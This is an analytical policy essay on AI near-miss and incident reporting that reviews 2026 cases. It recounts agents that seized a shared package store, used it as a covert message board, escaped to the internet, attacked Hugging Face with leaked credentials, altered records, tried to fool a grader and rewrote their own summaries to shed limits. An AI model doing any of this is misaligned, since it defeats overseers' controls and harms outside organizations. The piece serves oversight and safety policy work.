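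Anthropic has now restricted some kinds of internet access during its tests. If it had noticed the 19 visa forms in August 2025, it could have added these restrictions 11 months before a model wrote to the police.

The table is certainly incomplete. The newsletter writer Zvi reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of other organizations and lets each decide whether to make its case public. He also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are examining tens of thousands of possible incidents.

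### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents had been doing similar things for more than two months before they attacked Hugging Face. The company's technical report is detailed enough to compare what happened with who knew about it at the time. The "package store" was a service that let the agents download software without going online.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who knew at the time |
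|---|---|---|
| April 20 | Wrote a file to the package store for the first time | Nobody, as far as the report shows |
| May 8–13 | Tried to obtain files from outside their tests and left notes for one another in the store | Nobody, as far as the report shows |
| May 26 | Reached the internet without permission; separately, wrote to Hugging Face with other people's leaked credentials | An internal team saw messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
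| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the store | On-call staff, who traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym and decided not to stop the test |
| July 4–5 | Used the store so heavily that it failed | Security staff, who found the break-in and rebuilt the store |

The behavior was therefore visible before the attack on Hugging Face. By June 27, two weeks earlier, the on-call staff knew that agents in this test were using the store as a message board and to reach other systems. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp the importance of the message board even after the failure on July 4. Warnings had stalled inside Babcock & Wilcox in much the same way before Three Mile Island.

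The staff seem to have judged the June event by its outcome, letting the test continue because no outsider had complained and the agents appeared to be inside OpenAI's own network. They would have done better to ask what agents with that much control could do next. OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts the same people had correctly dismissed, so it is hard to know how much this one should have stood out. But stopping one test would have caused little disruption, so a modest suspicion should have been enough reason to do it.

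In July the security staff treated the break-in as a fault in the package store. They closed the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to the store's supplier, and the tests resumed on July 7. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet. The repair would have worked well for a mechanical fault such as a sticking float, but these agents were still trying to get out, like an attacker who switches targets when the first is protected.

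OpenAI found other warnings only when it searched its logs after the attack. During training, the models had increasingly cheated on tasks and tampered with the systems around them. Some of this behavior was rewarded, which made the models more likely to repeat it. Serious unauthorized messages between agents, such as those sharing data, became much more common, although unauthorized messages overall did not. Someone who saw only the events of June could have stopped the test, but probably could not have explained why the agents kept finding new routes.

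OpenAI says its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company already knew about the attack when it improved its searches.

METR could not check this account of who knew what, because OpenAI had limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13 and excluded its own response. Nolan (2026) also reports that OpenAI had not disclosed a similar episode earlier in the year, in which its agents took over a German wiki. Some employees had known about it for weeks, and the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story.

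### Similar failures, different causes

Within a few months, AI agents from two companies attacked outsiders during tests run by three organizations. This repetition makes a fluke unlikely, but the causes of the attacks differed more than their outcomes.

At OpenAI, impossible tasks played a large part. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent, and the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the board. METR found that agents took part in the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assignment.

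Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the test, and the models attacked real systems as if they were part of the exercise. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that one model, Mythos 5, kept stating that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence to the contrary. In another case, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, a model realized it had reached a real system and stopped.

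The testers at the UK Institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and the agents did not escape. In the case of the false police tip, Anthropic says the model was only producing sample text for a test on randomly chosen websites. Better isolation would have prevented that tip, but training the model to give up on impossible tasks probably would not have.

The incidents therefore pass the first test for only some of the feared harms. They are good precursors of an agent that does serious damage while trying too hard to finish a job. This tendency already occurs in ordinary use. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a gym-booking assistant that booked classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo.

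The incidents are weaker evidence about the kind of model Bostrom feared, one that hides harmful aims. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the program they thought would grade them, and METR found altered records in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. But the agents openly described these attempts in their written reasoning. One of METR's investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last, which could prove true if later models conceal more.

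A harm that has no mild form can still have precursor conditions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one, a lasting fault like the broken relief valve at South Texas. A missing filter matters even if nobody has attempted a biological attack. But a nuclear analyst could estimate how much risk the valve added, whereas the 133 million chats measure only exposure, and nobody knows how much risk each one carried.

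### Trying to score the UK test

The Institute's result is the best candidate for a score like the NRC's conditional core damage probability, because the Institute also counted the uneventful runs. It gave seven models cybersecurity challenges in 122 runs, and in 10 of them (8%) an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions would probably be between 4% and 15%.

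To estimate the chance that one more run would end in disaster, an analyst would need a probability for every later step:

| Step | Evidence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| An agent takes unauthorized action against a real target | 10 of 122 runs | 8% in this test |
| The target's own defenses fail | None of 19 actions succeeded | Below 16%, if the actions were independent |
| Nobody stops the agent before it does serious damage | One hour from discovery to containment in this case; eight days to the first alert at OpenAI | Unknown |
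| The damage grows into a disaster | No cases | Unknown |

For one of the ten runs that did go wrong, the first step would count as certain, as in a conditional core damage probability (CCDP), and the calculation would leave out the 8%.

Even the second figure is doubtful. The researchers told Axios that the 19 actions came from "a few connected behaviors". If only four of the actions were independent, the exact version of the rule of three would allow a failure rate of up to 53%. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get its code into someone else's software. Scientific American reports that the software's maintainer rejected the code, but one careful person's response is weak evidence of how the next would react.

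The last two steps make the estimate useless as a number. If the first two have probabilities of 8% and 16%, an analyst who guessed one in ten for each of the others would get a chance of about one in 8,000, while an analyst who guessed one in 1,000 for each would get about one in 80 million. Reasonable analysts could therefore differ by a factor of 10,000, far more than the NRC and the nuclear industry did over Rancho Seco.

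Incidents can still be ranked roughly without probabilities. Routine barriers stopped the visa forms and the police tip, and would probably have done so again. The UK case depended on one person's decision, and the outside barriers failed at Hugging Face. On June 27, OpenAI's staff could have used a similar ranking, based on which barriers remained between the agents and other people's systems.

The 8% is also not the rate at which agents misbehave in ordinary use, because the Institute asked the models to attack something, gave them internet access and switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against cyber misuse. It is also an average across models that behaved very differently. According to Scientific American, Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. That means Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs in which a model misbehaved,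 and five of the seven models accounted for none. If the 122 runs were divided equally among the models, Mythos 5 misbehaved in about half of its runs.

After the attack, OpenAI tested how often a model broke into systems outside its task. Preliminary results showed that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers' versions have. This was a different test, but if the same reduction applied here, 8% would become less than 0.08%, which is still up to 800 cases per million such tasks.

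### Capability tests as precursors made on purpose

Reactor operators regularly start their backup generators to check that they work. A capability test is similar, except that developers hope the model will fail. They ask it to attack a dummy target, often with its filters off, to learn whether it could do serious damage if it tried. Unlike an airline studying near collisions, a developer can produce hundreds of these precursors in a day, knows how many runs there were, and can test each new model before releasing it.

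Such a test estimates only one step of the accident sequence, the chance that an attack would succeed once a model attempted it. It does not measure how often the model would attempt one. Faulty tasks also distort the result. If all 198 unsolved tasks in ExploitGym are impossible, a model that solves 78% of the test has reached the highest possible score, but its developers may mistake the unsolved tasks for evidence of weaknesses.

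Tests of whether a model tends to misbehave come closer to an ordinary near miss. METR published such evidence in May 2026, seven weeks before the attack. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's findings, agents cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. This was a public warning about one cause of the attack, but not about its target.

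Testing can also start the accident. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the three organizations in Anthropic's first disclosure all began in tests of hacking ability, as the 1986 Chernobyl explosion began during a safety test. Developers switch off some barriers to get an accurate measurement, so the remaining ones have to contain a model whose abilities nobody yet knows. At OpenAI, the remaining barriers were not independent because many tests shared one package store and one set of credentials for it. The store, like the float at the fuel depot, could therefore defeat several protections at once.

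### Lessons from models that are already gone

An AI model may be obsolete before anyone finishes investigating it, whereas a reactor may run for 40 years after an engineer discovers a bad valve. On July 25, OpenAI shut down the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, less than two weeks after the agents' last action against the company. The January break-in at Anthropic involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and by the time Anthropic discovered the break-in, testers were studying Mythos 5.

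Lessons about the test environment stay useful longest, because internet access left on by mistake, shared credentials and alerts that reach nobody with authority are dangerous with any capable model. On July 19, a different OpenAI model regained administrator control by using material that the earlier agents had left behind, so replacing the model had not removed the hazard.

Findings about a model's habits may become outdated sooner, because a new training method can remove a habit or produce another. But cheating on hard tasks has persisted through several generations of models, and OpenAI describes it as a problem in all current leading models. Developers can check whether it persists by testing each new model in situations where its predecessors failed. These tests would work better if developers understood the causes of the failures, but even investigators disagree about them. OpenAI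 concluded that its agents attacked Hugging Face to find solutions to their tasks. METR, which read over a thousand of the transcripts, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grading program worked.

### The evidence that investigators need

AI developers have a great advantage over the aviation industry of 1974 because their systems record nearly everything, without anyone having to decide to report it. METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for further break-ins.

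A search of complete logs can still miss incidents. Anthropic's software flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found all four break-ins that were already known, but a search that misses half of all cases would still find four out of four about 6% of the time. METR also relied on AI models to read most of its material and warns that their judgment was often poor.

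Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework adapted from the study of human error in accidents. They divide the causes of incidents into system factors, such as training and standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the task and the available tools; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. The Hugging Face attack had all three. OpenAI had trained the model to persist, some tasks were impossible, and the agents wrongly expected the grading program to check how they had obtained their answers. It made no such check, so they could have cheated without attacking anyone.

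The framework also lists the evidence needed to test such explanations. METR had much of it:

| Evidence | What it can show | What METR had |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | What each agent did and the reasons it gave | Transcripts and messages, with some gaps and alterations |
| System documentation and access | Whether training or instructions caused the behavior | No access to the main model; training outside the agreed scope |
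| Information about tools | What the agents could reach | Data on request, but no direct access to OpenAI's systems |

METR could therefore study the context and the agents' mistakes quite well, but the explanation based on training comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information from METR's report. METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges weighing the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in the future.

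Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep this evidence and give it to investigators on request. Records of agents that were not involved in an incident would also help. METR's transcripts came almost entirely from agents that had used the message board, although OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. To learn why 1,200 agents joined the board, an investigator would need the records of agents that had the same tasks but did not join, just as the *Challenger* commission needed the records of flights without O-ring damage.

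## Proposals for near-miss reporting about AI

On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff found agents in control of the company's package store. No law appears to have required OpenAI to tell anyone outside the company. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. Companies, governments and researchers have since proposed several ways to share such warnings, some modeled on NASA's program for pilots.

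### Catalogs built from the news

Searchable public catalogs record how AI systems have failed. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors link each entry to published accounts, mostly news stories. The OECD, an organization of mainly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in the news. The monitor also lists hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm.

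Neither catalog can include a near miss that a company keeps private. Anthropic's models submitted 19 visa forms in August 2025, but the public could not learn of them until the company announced them 14 months later. Journalists also prefer to report failures that are harmful, funny or connected with a famous company. The catalogs are therefore useful for checking whether a kind of failure has happened before, but not for estimating how often it happens.

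Kris Shrishak made a similar complaint in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023 and proposed that people who develop and deploy AI report near misses to a voluntary, confidential and nonpunitive system like aviation's. Their reports could explain how someone prevented the harm, which news stories seldom cover.

### Legal duties in Europe, California and New York

Governments have begun to require reports from the largest AI developers.

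| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice | No |
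| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only some cases of deception by a model |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers, to a new state office | The same as in California | 72 hours | The same as in California |

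The EU's code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list of triggers. It calls for near-miss data only when a company is already reporting a serious incident that may be connected with the near misses.

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organization GovAI. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had explained in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, why it might fall short. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and nobody was hurt in the breach.

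The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach arguably met the testing condition, since OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, not their honesty. They were less sure that it met the deception condition, because little was known in July about what the agents had tried to hide.

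The investigations published in August strengthened the case that deception had occurred, since they described altered records and attempts to fool the grading program. But a developer with a 15-day deadline would have had to decide whether to report long before then. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes reporting depend on facts that only an investigation can establish. The increased risk of catastrophe was the hardest condition to meet and is also the most open to argument.

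Some proposals would instead have companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behavior or a failed safeguard. This would catch many more near misses. However, letting companies decide what counts as "unexpected" is risky, because they may not report problems they have grown used to. NASA's managers had stopped finding foam strikes unexpected by the time one destroyed *Columbia*, and AI developers have watched their models cheat on tests for years.

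OpenAI notified the EU authorities about Hugging Face. But according to GovAI, EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learn with one another. Lessons may spread even less under the American state laws, because a report needs little more than the date and a short summary. Some of these laws also restrict what a state may share about a company's internal use of its models, even with federal officials who may be better able to act on it.

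### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Two weeks after OpenAI announced its part in the breach, an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential exchange for reports about AI agents. The alliance had formed on July 27 and soon had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting of SAFE. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance.

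The draft invites developers, companies that deploy AI, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. Governments could attend only as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*. Members would have to report three kinds of incident, along with certain near misses:

- An AI system gets into or exploits somebody else's system without authorization.
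- It breaches confidential information.
- It keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized.

The rule applies regardless of intent, so it would have covered Anthropic's models even if they believed they were in a simulation. This avoids the argument about deception that makes the state laws so hard to apply.

A member would keep the agent's instructions, the record of its actions and reasoning, and the permissions and credentials it used. The member would tell affected organizations as soon as possible, and Cybersecurity Dive reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. The member would send the exchange a confidential report within four business days. It would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, unless security or legal reasons prevented it, and report on its repairs within 90 days.

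OpenAI told Hugging Face of its role on July 20. If the deadlines had run from that day, the confidential report would have been due on July 24, the public account on August 19 and the update on October 18. OpenAI announced its role on July 21 and published its technical report in late August, so these deadlines would not have made the information public much sooner.

Reporting deadlines could have mattered more before the attack. If the team that saw agents reach the internet on May 26 had also known that agents were writing to Hugging Face with leaked credentials, a report would have been due on June 1, almost six weeks before the attack. The June 27 discovery, if it counted as a near miss, would have required a report by July 2, nine days before the attack. But a deadline helps only if staff recognize an event as reportable, and OpenAI's staff had decided that the June event did not even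 justify stopping the test.

The draft's supporters compare SAFE with NASA's reporting system. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which announced the draft, promises shared learning without blame and an exchange that no single company controls. An Nvidia executive told Axios that the software around an agent could serve as its flight recorder. These comparisons mix two different institutions. NASA collects pilots' reports without investigating them, while the investigators who read flight recorders after a crash publish the airline's name. SAFE would ask members to report as frankly as pilots do and then publish an account of what went wrong.

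The exchange would also give its members no legal protection. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, an unsigned newsletter article, points out that someone suing a member could demand the evidence it preserves for the exchange. Nvidia's deputy security chief said there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. That is little evidence of whether the developers with the most to report would share, since they were not in the alliance.

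In *Safe for Whom?*, published by CircleID, Gabriel Accascina notes that SAFE has no public institution playing the role that NASA plays. Accascina is a former United Nations official who once reported his own mistake to NASA. He wants the exchange to admit organizations such as the OECD while it is still deciding what counts as an incident, because those definitions will be hard to change later.

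In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still presented SAFE as a request for comments. The exchange does not appear to have started taking reports.

### OpenAI's own disclosure process

OpenAI introduced a process of its own on September 16. Any employee can flag behavior that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Safety staff then decide whether to investigate and whether to tell the public. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes three tracks:

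| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | None |

OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have gone into the third track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The most serious cases therefore have no deadline. This is partly reasonable, since they take the longest to understand, but OpenAI could set a date for a short first notice, as SAFE would.

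OpenAI published six cases with the announcement. In one, models had used a software repository as a message board, much as the agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. In another, a model rewrote the summaries it used to continue its work so that it would disregard its usual limits, and OpenAI found 27 instances of this, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. News-based catalogs cannot capture near misses like these.

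Publication was still slow. OpenAI said it had observed the cases in the previous six months, but *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, in The Indian Express, dates one of them to October 2025. In that case, a model uploaded a file so it could cite it. OpenAI admitted that it had often waited until it had several cases to publish together. It also warned that the reports do not show how often such behavior occurs.

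OpenAI's process is voluntary, and outsiders cannot check which cases the company decided not to publish. Its best feature is that a worried engineer can raise a case without first proving it was serious. It would be a stronger safeguard if someone outside the company could also see the flagged cases it does not publish.

### The American practices of October 2026

The White House was slower to take up public reporting. The plan it showed companies in early August for overseeing the most capable models included no process for public reporting, according to Axios' *Scoop*. After Anthropic disclosed the visa forms in October, the president's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing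 a reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

Without a law behind it, the demand seems to have mainly political force, although it sounds mandatory. Axios had reported weeks earlier that Congress had passed no law defining an AI incident or specifying how companies should report one. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

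On October 16, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); and the National Security Agency (NSA). National Law Review gives their two new definitions:

- A **control incident** occurs when agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures an operator has set to limit the task or keep humans in charge.
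- A **control near-miss** is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

A control incident can happen without affecting anyone outside the company. If it harms nobody, it is a near miss by the ordinary definition. A control near-miss comes one step before a control incident. The agents that took over OpenAI's package store in June had already caused a control incident. Their first attempts in May to get files from outside their tests would probably have counted as at least control near-misses.

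This sets a much earlier threshold than California's, but words such as "significant" and "reasonably foreseeable" leave companies plenty of discretion. The definitions also cover only events. If a company discovers that a safety filter has been off for months, the definitions don't cover it because nothing uninstructed has happened, whereas a reactor owner would have to report a comparable fault.

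Actions that an attacker tricks an agent into taking don't count as control incidents either. Hoefer defends this distinction because a manipulated agent needs a different remedy from one that breaks the rules unprompted. But a company may not know at first which kind it has, so it would be safer to report both and sort them afterward.

Under the practices, companies should preserve the model and its logs, including actions that the controls blocked. Humans should verify the main facts, and investigators should also check them with models from a different family. Before restarting an agent, the company should confirm that its strengthened controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it. This check would not have been enough at OpenAI in July, when the agents found a new way out within a day of the restart. But under the practices, companies should also expect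 agents to find weaknesses, which requires looking for routes that no agent has used yet.

The practices let companies voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA after meeting their legal duties. They also ask companies to notify organizations whose systems an agent compromised. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a security executive, complains that the practices give those organizations little help in protecting themselves. By his count, four developers disclosed about 30 cases between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. His company sells security services, but the delays he describes are real. For example, OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian government about the Medicare statistics website.

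Australia's government plans to require AI companies to report incidents involving rogue agents to both the affected organization and the Australian Signals Directorate, according to ASPI (2026), an Australian policy institute that cites ABC News. It hopes to introduce the law before the end of 2026. The law would address the complaint about late notice to victims. ASPI's description does not make clear whether companies would also have to report an event that affected nobody outside the company.

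### GovAI's recommendations and the academic designs

GovAI makes seven recommendations to lawmakers. Each would have made a difference in at least one of the 2026 cases.

| Recommendation | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | OpenAI had no evident duty to report the takeover of its package store |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an internal test |
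| Require independent investigation of serious events | OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and excluded its own response |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| Specify what data developers must keep | METR's transcripts had gaps and alterations |
| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | The draft of SAFE offered companies none |
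| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI repaired the package store, and agents soon got out again |

The last recommendation may matter most, because the controllers in Washington and the engineers at Texas City reported their concerns but did not get the change they wanted. It also takes the most work, since someone has to read the plans, understand them and go back to check.

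*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei et al., 2025) examines nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries. It concludes that designers must decide seven things: the system's purpose, who sends and receives reports, which types of event count, how close to harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, who may know the sender's identity, and what happens after a report is made. These choices affect one another. For example, a system meant to punish negligence needs compulsory reports and the senders' names, while one meant to discover unfamiliar hazards can work without either.

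In 2025, Lindsey Gailmard and colleagues at Stanford University proposed basing AI reporting on a different model, the system for reporting harmful side effects of medicines. Drug companies must tell the US Food and Drug Administration about serious cases, and doctors and patients may also report directly. This model suits AI products whose problems emerge only after many people have used them. It is less suited to events inside a developer's laboratory, where there is no equivalent of a doctor or patient to notice them. Gailmard and colleagues think a government could start small and expand the system over time.

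### Who would report, and to whom

At an AI developer, the closest equivalent to a pilot is an engineer who watches a test or reads the logs. She may fear for her job or for the colleagues who set up the test, while her employer fears lawsuits, regulators and delays to its next model. A promise to protect the company does not automatically protect her. California's law forbids developers to punish certain employees who warn of catastrophic danger, but an engineer who has noticed something odd may not think it is that serious. She needs a way to report it, inside or outside the company, before she knows what it means.

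NIST could receive these reports because, like NASA, it has technical staff and no power to fine the companies concerned. But the agencies also want reports to go to the NSA, a Pentagon official is designing the White House's process, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several developers. A company could reasonably worry about where its report would end up. A federal regulation stops the FAA from using pilots' reports against them, and reports to NIST would need similar protection. Britain's AI Security Institute also has technical expertise without a regulator's powers, but it runs tests itself and caused one of the incidents of July 2026, so it would sometimes receive reports about its own work.

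Deployers are organizations, such as banks and hospitals, that use someone else's AI model. The employee who supervises an AI agent is the person most likely to notice a near miss, such as a payment that the agent prepared and the employee cancelled. The deployer may hesitate to report it for fear of customer complaints, its own regulator or a dispute with the AI company. It may also be unable to explain the event, because the AI company often holds the records of the agent's actions.

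Contracts could remove some obstacles to near-miss reporting by letting deployers report without the AI company's permission and giving them the relevant records. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 called for stronger contract terms on notification and on each company's responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The records can contain private information about customers, and MeriTalk says participants also raised this conflict between sharing records and protecting privacy. Existing industry centers that share warnings about cyberattacks could receive the reports, remove the names and share information about any fault that appears at several organizations.

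Reports from deployers matter most for models that anyone can download. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that the developer cannot see what happens to such a model after it is downloaded. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its methods as it spreads. New York's law applies to the developers of the most expensive models, so it could easily fail to cover an accident with a smaller one.

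Users are in some ways more like passengers than pilots, because they can report that an assistant gave dangerous advice or sent an email they had not approved, but they rarely know why. They may also hesitate to reveal a private conversation, and removing names from reports would help with this. Outside researchers who look for flaws may fear losing their accounts or facing legal action, so a promise not to penalize good-faith research would help them.

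A consumer protection agency or an independent charity could receive users' reports. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends combining such reports with mandatory and voluntary ones from organizations. If an agent service had four million users and one in 1,000 filed a report each month, about four full-time staff could spend ten minutes on each report. Investigating the worst cases would take many more people, and reports can easily accumulate faster than people learn from them, as they have in England's hospitals.

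### Immunity and accountability

A candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew and when, as Hoefer notes, so companies have good reason to want protection. A reader named Justin Philip Flores replied to Accascina that lawmakers would be unlikely to offer AI companies immunity after so many disclosures of failed containment. He also said that radar shows air traffic controllers when an aircraft strays even if the pilot doesn't report it, but nobody outside an AI company can see most of what its agents do.

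Flores's point weakens the usual argument for immunity. A pilot who reports to NASA is protected from a penalty he may well face if he doesn't report. A developer that keeps quiet about what an agent did in its own laboratory is much less likely to be found out, so immunity is worth less to it. Immunity would probably bring in more reports if outside auditors could also search the developer's logs. GovAI's combination of compulsory reporting, independent investigation and a trial of legal protection therefore makes more sense than immunity alone.

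The protection could be narrow, like the FAA's waiver, which spares a pilot the penalty but not the finding of a violation. An AI regulator could waive its own fines for a company that reports promptly, unless the company had left the same fault unrepaired after an earlier report. People harmed by the agent could still sue. Lawmakers could also copy the hospital privilege by protecting a company's analysis of the event but not its original logs.

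Without a rule of this kind, companies will protect themselves in other ways. The American practices do not mention legal privilege, and National Law Review advises companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate. That advice is sensible, but engineers may write less frankly when the main aim is to keep their findings out of court.

### Secrecy and warning

Confidentiality keeps pilots willing to report, but an organization needs to know at once if an AI agent has entered its systems. Philadelphia's police criticized a delay of about two months over the false murder tip. A developer can reduce the conflict by immediately telling the victim which systems are at risk and leaving the full explanation for later. For everyone else, Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential and publishing the lessons, with narrow exceptions that someone outside the company can review.

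Near-miss reports about AI will be harder to anonymize than those in aviation. NASA can conceal one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a few companies build the most capable models. Most experts could guess which company had sent a report about 1,200 agents sharing a message board. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymize their reports, which would help with common failures but not with unusual ones. For those, a promise to limit how others may use the report will probably protect the company more than removing its name.

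Developers also worry about giving trade secrets to competitors, since an account of why an agent misbehaved may reveal how its developer trained it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, warns that information sharing depends on trust and should not be confused with incident reporting. Airlines dealt with a similar problem by pooling their flight data at MITRE, and AI companies could do the same with an organization that sells neither models nor chips. SAFE's drafters include Nvidia, which may make it harder for SAFE to attract companies that compete with Nvidia or buy from it.

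Competition law is a smaller obstacle than companies sometimes suggest. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. A report about an escaped agent does not need to mention prices or release dates. An agreement among competitors to delay their models because of such a report would raise a more serious legal question, so the receiver should circulate the facts and let each company decide what to do.

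Publishing a report can also teach attackers. A company can fix an ordinary software flaw before describing it, but a harmful tendency in a model may have no quick fix. A security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* argues that this makes near misses especially valuable, because other companies can watch for the same behavior. The receiver could publish what the agent did and which safeguard failed, while restricting access to the working attack and details of how the company detected it.

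Future models may also learn from the reports, since developers train models on public text. A detailed account of how monitors caught one agent could help another evade detection. The American practices address a related danger by warning companies not to retrain a model in a way that makes its misbehavior harder to detect. It is uncertain how much a published report would help a model, but another hospital or bank rarely needs the details of detection methods.

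### Compulsory and voluntary reports

Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that voluntarily disclose information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. A legal duty to report would reduce this unfairness. The usual reply is that compulsory reporting produces minimal, defensive accounts, and that no law can define every warning worth reporting, especially for a new technology. Mandatory reporting can work, as it does for American nuclear reactors, but the NRC has inspectors at every plant and decades of experience in defining reportable faults.

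Lawmakers could avoid the hardest definitions by requiring reports of a few kinds of events that computers can detect without anyone judging the model's intent, such as an agent reaching a system outside its permitted list, using a credential nobody gave it, or switching off a monitor. Developers would also have to report any safeguard that had been off or broken for longer than a set time. Engineers could report other concerns through a separate voluntary channel with stronger promises of confidentiality.

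Even these simple triggers could produce many reports. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly examining tens of thousands of possible incidents, most of which will probably be trivial or duplicates. A developer could report routine cases as monthly counts, along with the number of times its agents ran, and write a full report only when an agent had passed most of the barriers between it and other people's systems. If auditors sometimes checked the counts against the logs, the receiver could compare rates over time, which NASA cannot do with pilots' reports.
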